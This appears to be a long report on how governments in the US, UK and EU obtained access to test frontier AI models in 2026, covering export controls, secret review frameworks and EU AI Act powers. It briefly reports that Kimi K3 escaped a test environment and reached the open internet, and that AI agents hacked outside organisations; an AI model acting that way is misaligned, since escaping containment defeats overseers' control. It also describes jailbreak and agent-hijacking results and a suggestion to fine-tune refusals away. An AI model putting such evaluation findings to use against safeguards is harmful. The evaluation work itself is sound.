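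The process is legally voluntary. Developers face no penalty for staying out, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. In practice, the government can make refusal unpleasant in other ways, because it is a large customer and controls exports. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, a restriction that CAISI later helped lift. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* called this a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". In June, the White House also publicly urged Meta to sign up (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

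### A framework that companies had to memorise

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. But the administration decided not to publish the framework. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. On 4 August officials showed it to invited companies, who could not scan or photograph it and so had to rely on memory.

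Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. This may be broader than the order's hacking threshold. The government would limit which employees could use a model during the 30 days, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access. The word "store" suggests that some developers might have to hand over a copy of the weights, a much larger step than opening an API. Nobody has said publicly whether this is the plan. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which reduces the risk that the government tests one version and the public gets another.

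A month later, companies still did not know how to begin a review or who in government would see their models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling the industry "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

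Early reviews went ahead anyway. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. In late September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball described this as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

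### The case for early access, and the objections

The best argument for the order is that it could give defenders time. A model that finds flaws in widely used software helps both attackers and defenders, so a head start of a few weeks can let defenders fix the flaws first. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might get access to covered models. The NSA knows more about state hackers than CAISI does. Secret benchmarks also make it harder for a developer to tune a model to stay just below the threshold.

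That argument doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because a company could know how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how to appeal without learning any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Firms that the White House did not brief may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, wants different things from the government than McGuire does, but he also objects to rules that outsiders can't read. He told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

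RUSI objects that the United States sees models before its allies do, on criteria that outsiders cannot examine. It contrasts this with the EU, whose powers to evaluate models are set out in a published law.

Another complaint is that the framework excludes open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that many of the best open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption could help their makers. But a voluntary framework was unlikely to bring in Chinese companies, and the government can test their models once the weights are released.

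### CAISI loses its voice

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

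Despite the pause, CAISI published two reports on Chinese models in July, one of them jointly with AISI. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. It had also lost two directors. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has filled in since.

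CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre still publishes advice on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft for public comment, appeared on 24 November.

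### Five reports on Chinese models

Each of CAISI's published reports on Chinese models found that they trailed the best American models, though the gap varied by model and task.

| Model and developer | Published | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
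| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Far behind the best American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The first report compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said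 the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates".

The American lead in CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek came largely from closed models. One of the four American models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released with open weights. In a later table in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, covering software, science and mathematics, and lost on the two hacking tests. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek costs more to use also rests on one American model that was 35% cheaper at similar performance, so it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general.

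The results of the political tests depended heavily on language. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, although the Action Plan had called for such tests. Khanna asked whether CAISI would resume the tests.

### How CAISI measures a lag in months

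CAISI combines results from many benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, on the same scale. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In a simple version of the method, the probability that a model solves a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(b-\theta)/400}}$$

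A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one 400 points better succeeds about 91% of the time. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, even if some models skipped some tasks. A Chinese model's lag is the time since American models reached the same ability.

A gap measured in months is easier to understand than a list of scores, but it hides differences between skills. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier at hacking. A different choice of benchmarks would also give a different number. Khanna's letter estimates that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind, but that estimate refers to a different set of models, so it can't be compared directly with DeepSeek V4's eight months.

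### Running GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It used a version compressed to an 8-bit format because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings, and for mathematics it used a prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

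A tester who sets up a rival's model badly will underestimate it, and may have little incentive to correct the error. CAISI therefore repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks and got the same results, which is good evidence that it had not handicapped the model. CAISI tested the American models through cloud APIs, with the developers' outer filters off for the tests of ability and on for the tests of safeguards.

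Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. CAISI disagreed. On PortBench, its private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 75.3% and 87.1%. CAISI stressed that nobody could have trained on its private test. Keeping the test private has that advantage, but it also prevents Z.ai from checking whether the test is fair.

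The security results were more favourable to the Chinese developer than those of 2025. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2, though it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it. At least on hijacking, it now seems too sweeping to predict, as a proposal in Just Security for common testing standards did, that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack.

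### Kimi K3 before and after its weights came out

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a first assessment on 23 July, so they had to test a hosted version. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting arrangement limited which tests they ran. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability therefore rests on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

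Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's earlier report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, which suggests how much the set-up can affect results. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also used The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network like the one that Mythos Preview completed in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

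Even when a model's weights are public, a tester needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 35 GPUs of the kind that held Gemini in Google's enclave. The tester also becomes responsible for containing the model. Khanna's letter cites a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's test environment in August and reached the open internet.

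### The five questions for closed and open models

| Question | Closed American models | Chinese models with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machine? | The developer or a cloud company, in the tests CAISI has described | CAISI, on cloud-based servers |
| What can CAISI see and do? | Prompt the model before release, often without safeguards | Read and change everything in the model, but only after release |
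| What stops a leak? | Confidentiality terms, security rules and criminal law | The weights need no protection, and CAISI's questions stay on its servers |
| How does CAISI know that the model is genuine? | Mostly the developer's word | It has the published file |
| Who can end the access? | The developer or the White House | Nobody, for a model CAISI has already downloaded |

The government has some advantages over a private evaluator such as METR when it tests American models. A company that lies to a federal agency risks prosecution, as does an official who leaks a company's trade secrets. But the threat of prosecution doesn't help CAISI detect a lie, and NIST has not described any technical check on which model a developer supplies.

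Because the weights are open, CAISI can test the model without relying on Z.ai's honesty or goodwill. Z.ai can't see the test questions, give the testers a specially cautious model or withdraw the copy after a bad report. Other researchers can download the same file and repeat the public tests, so readers who distrust the US government have some way to check its findings.

CAISI has used only part of this freedom. Its GLM-5.2 report covers the model's behaviour, not its activations or gradients. The testers also left the model's trained refusals in place, and CAISI acknowledged that its results therefore show only the minimum a malicious user could get. CAISI could have fine-tuned a copy to stop refusing and tested it again without anyone's permission, which would have given a better estimate of the danger.

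CAISI also can't tell from the weights how Z.ai trained the model or what data it used, and it could miss a backdoor even with full access.

The weights also do not show what users of Z.ai's own service get. CAISI did not test the Z.ai or DeepSeek APIs and warned that they might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A company can add filters or censorship to its service, or quietly replace the model. CAISI could test the service as a customer, but it would again have to trust the company that runs it.

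The largest gap in CAISI's testing is unreleased models. CAISI can examine some of OpenAI's and Google's models before release, but it learns what a Chinese model can do only when the developer chooses to release it, and by then hackers can have the weights too. Moonshot or Z.ai could also decide to keep its next model closed. CAISI would then have to request access from a company that is based in a rival state and has little reason to agree.

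## The US export directive of June 2026 and the loss of foreign access

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was foreign. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. In September, AISI did not get to test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release, and Anthropic did not explain why.

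### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

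The dates below come from that statement, Lutnick's letters and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce sends the directive | None | None |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts "trusted partners" | None | More than 100 US institutions |
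| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | None yet | The same US institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | US institutions, with talks about foreign partners |

The second letter listed the exempt institutions in an annex. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), it also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own but did not mention Fable.

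### How the restriction ended

Sources disagree about whether the controls were fully lifted on 30 June. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* says that Fable returned after "the introduction of a nationality-verification regime", and S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial. But Lutnick wrote in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the controls in the June letter "are withdrawn" and that exporting either model no longer required a licence. The post sets no condition about nationality, so the licence requirement ended outright.

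The story about nationality checks may come from a coincidence, because Anthropic had updated its privacy policy four days before the directive to let it ask some users for identity documents. It had announced those checks in April, and one of its engineers said they had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. Most American driving licences also don't show citizenship. "Partial" fairly describes what customers experienced, because foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the legal barrier had gone.

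Anthropic changed the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

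The new classifier complicates research on Fable 5. AISI and others tested the safeguards before launch, so their results describe an earlier version of the system. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often. The company tells users when Opus 4.8 has taken over, but an automated test that ignores the notice would record Opus's answers as Fable's.

### The letter and its legal basis

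The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes lists of items that need an export licence. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS can issue these letters quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Other companies may never learn a letter's contents, but Bloomberg published this one four days later.

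The letter rested on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (republished in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This provision fits the order badly because it covers only certain countries, while the order bans foreigners from every country, including Britain and Canada.

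Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks whether Commerce followed the public notice procedure in the 2018 act. It also asks whether other models had the same abilities and whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before the order.

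### Whether remote use is an export

Under the export rules, sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A customer's use of Fable does not obviously involve either kind of export, because the weights stay on the servers.

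Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is very hard to call a release. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access doesn't count. Mayer Brown adds that BIS published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

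Commerce's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers let a foreign company reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access gradually transfers the technology. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps Anthropic but is imperfect, because distillation can be automated on a scale that reverse engineering usually can't.

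The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. That could justify blocking certain answers, but it doesn't easily justify blocking all use of a model, and the letter named no controlled items.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. That may have left the court with little to decide, so whether Commerce had exceeded its powers remained unresolved.

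Whether remote access counts as an export matters more for researchers than for ordinary customers, because deeper access looks more like an export. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. Activations are an intermediate case, because enough of them reveal the weights. A foreign researcher running NDIF-style experiments on a closed American model would have a weaker legal position than someone chatting with it, though a strict download limit like the one Bau proposed would help the researcher's case. Sending the weights to an enclave in another country would be riskier still, since the model itself would cross the border and Commerce would not need a new theory about remote access to call that an export.

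The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. The Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption, though the public could use Fable but never obtained a copy. The argument seems much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The June letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, but it didn't say how. Anthropic said the only evidence it had received was verbal and concerned a possible jailbreak of Fable.

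That evidence concerned a report from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that a general standard of recalling products over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

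Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Fable's safeguards were sound. On launch day, AISI's red team had reported substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak after about two days' work, so the government had some reason to worry. But a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If the safeguards were too weak, Commerce should have wanted Fable withdrawn from everyone, which its order didn't require.

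A restriction on foreigners makes more sense if officials feared that Mythos would reach a hostile state through a customer. Semafor reported that officials were concerned that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. A worldwide ban is also easier to enforce than a list of banned countries, because users can hide where they are. Still, the ban was a very broad response to concern about one partner.

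The government has not published the assessment behind its decision. In July Kessler said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the directive and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own account would help show whether its findings supported the order, but by then officials had told it to pause its public reports.

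### Foreign government testers during the shutdown

Neither AISI, Anthropic nor the Commerce Department appears to have said publicly whether AISI could use either model between 12 and 30 June.

The documents suggest that AISI could not get access under the directive. The directive covered foreign people and organisations everywhere, and no published part of it exempts allied governments or safety testers. Anthropic said it had removed access "for all users". The exemptions of 26 June went to American institutions and to Anthropic's own staff. AISI may have obtained an individual licence or a private exception, but nobody has reported one. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions restricted access for non-US safety institutes, without naming AISI. By late July AISI certainly had Mythos 5, the model behind most of that month's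 incident.

The EU's loss is better documented. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

American evaluators could lose access too. Even a private group with no foreign staff would have lost its customer access when Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. After that, any employee who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident would have needed a licence or an exemption, and such employees are common on AI research teams.

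Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, gave the clearest reaction from another national institute. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reported Kim's statement that the restrictions had unsettled the world's leading institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. The request is modest, since it would give the institutes time to prepare but no say in the decision. Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

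An institute with such a warning could finish its most important tests first and save the outputs. It could not keep a copy of the model, as CAISI could with GLM-5.2.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to give the model to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, according to the Financial Times report as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

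Anthropic gave no public reason for the decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company also didn't link it to AISI's July findings about Mythos 5. At least three explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is pressure from Washington. CNBC had reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary. Another possibility is that Anthropic wanted to avoid more embarrassing findings, though nothing published supports this beyond the timing. A third is caution. After the July incident, Anthropic paused some external cyber tests, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), and AISI paused its own riskiest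 ones. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time, so AISI could still do useful work. Pressure from Washington is the most likely explanation because American organisations did get Mythos 5.1, though Ticong points out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 when that model was also limited to selected US organisations.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and mentioned the GPT-6 Astra test, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Privately, officials feared that American developers would become more protectionist. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that the US government alone would review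 the most advanced models.

Commentators disagreed about the remedy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law requiring such tests would help if Anthropic had preferred not to share the model, but much less against an American order, because a company facing conflicting laws would probably obey its own government and withdraw the model from Britain.

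AISI eventually got access to Mythos 5.1, and the October study by Järviniemi and colleagues includes it. AISI therefore lost access during the weeks before release, when its findings could still have changed the safeguards. According to Ticong, AISI had received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development during their earlier cooperation, and its findings led the company to change its defences.

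### The September request and later models

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to let American agencies test new models before AISI did. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily contradict this, since American agencies may have finished testing that model first.

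The request put American testing first and did not exclude Britain permanently, but going second can leave AISI little or no time to test a model before release. If the American review ends the day before release, AISI gets one day. Neither company confirmed to Kelly whether it had held anything back. AISI had Opus 5.5 in time for the October study, but the study doesn't show whether AISI had the model before 22 September.

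The administration dropped the request in October. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

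OpenAI has continued to cooperate, as AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, and neither the company nor AISI appears to have said whether AISI received it beforehand. A statement from either would help show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

### The five questions for a foreign tester

Anthropic ran the models throughout, partly on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies are all American, so a foreign tester could not have avoided the directive by choosing a different host.

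Outsiders had ordinary use of Fable 5, lost all access in one evening, and later regained it with a stricter filter. Government testers normally get more than ordinary use, but the directive as published did not distinguish them from the public.

The Commerce Department treated foreign access itself as the leak to prevent. Testers' own confidential material had less protection. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it would also store the test questions of a researcher using an ordinary account. Testers under special agreements may have better terms.

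The directive made it slightly harder to prove which model a tester was using, because Fable 5 had different safeguards in July than in June but kept the same name.

Foreign testers need the consent of both Anthropic and the Commerce Department, though they have no contract with the department. Anthropic could end their access by declining to share a model, without having to explain why. The Commerce Department could end it with a letter, and doing so took about 90 minutes.

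### Could these interruptions be exceptions?

The year 2026 was arguably unusual. Both government restrictions ended within three weeks. Anthropic's relations with the administration were exceptionally bad, because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The June executive order has since given developers a regular way to show models to the government before launch, which should make a surprise order afterwards less likely. AISI eventually got access to Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

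The quarrel with Anthropic can't explain everything, though, because in June OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the September request covered both companies. The legal power also remains available. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Commerce withdrew the requirements four days later without conceding that it had lacked the authority to impose them. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

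The interruptions were also badly timed for testers. Both restrictions came within days of a major launch, and future ones probably would too, because new models alarm governments. The interruptions lasted only about 35 days in total, and a business that uses AI for routine work could switch to an older model. An institute that gets a week with each new model can't do that, so even rare interruptions could make AISI miss its most important tests.

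A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The guarantee could be simple. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted more than 100 institutions by listing them in an annex, and a similar list of allied testing institutes, agreed in advance, could have kept AISI working through June. The United States could still cancel the agreement, but doing so would break a promise to an ally.

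## The EU AI Act: access that a developer can be made to give

METR, AISI and CAISI test closed models because developers let them, but the European Union's AI Act can require a developer to give access to its model. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Private evaluators have a weaker route through a separate code of practice, in which developers promise them adequate access.

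### What the AI Office can demand

The process normally starts with a request for documents. *Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with anything else it needs to check whether they comply. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the documents don't settle the matter. It can also investigate models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, without first showing that the documents were insufficient. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert. The steps are as follows:

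1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission requests access, stating its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.
4. The AI Office's staff, or experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model.
5. If they find a serious systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

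Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, gives the details. The European Commission can ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for everything that the developer's employees can access. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which would help keep their test questions secret. The testers would still need some way to confirm that the logging was off.

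Each decision has its own deadline for providing access to a model, and the regulation sets no standard number of days. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons.

A developer can object to an expert's independence but can't veto the expert. The Commission has to consider whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but they could be a problem for experienced evaluators, since most of their experience comes from working with developers.

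### Fines and the right to reply

A developer that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for these models. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If $T$ is turnover in euros,

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\; 15{,}000{,}000)$$

The 3% applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. One with €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

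Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for this process if a developer appears to have broken a rule and serious damage is likely. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

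### What has happened since August 2026

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Between those dates, the EU amended the AI Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some parts of the Act but left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged.

The European Commission said before the August date that it would still prefer informal "technical compliance dialogues" and would use its new powers where the dialogues weren't enough. It first used those powers on 24 August, when the AI Office sent developers formal questions under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*)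 that the questions to the most advanced developers covered security against theft and how much access they gave outside evaluators. She did not name the companies. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

More requests followed incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office had decided the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies for further details, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU.

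The Commission has used Article 91 several times but does not appear to have used Article 92. Uuk describes an open letter in which three European organisations and supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency tested Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had offered access.

The Commission's statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

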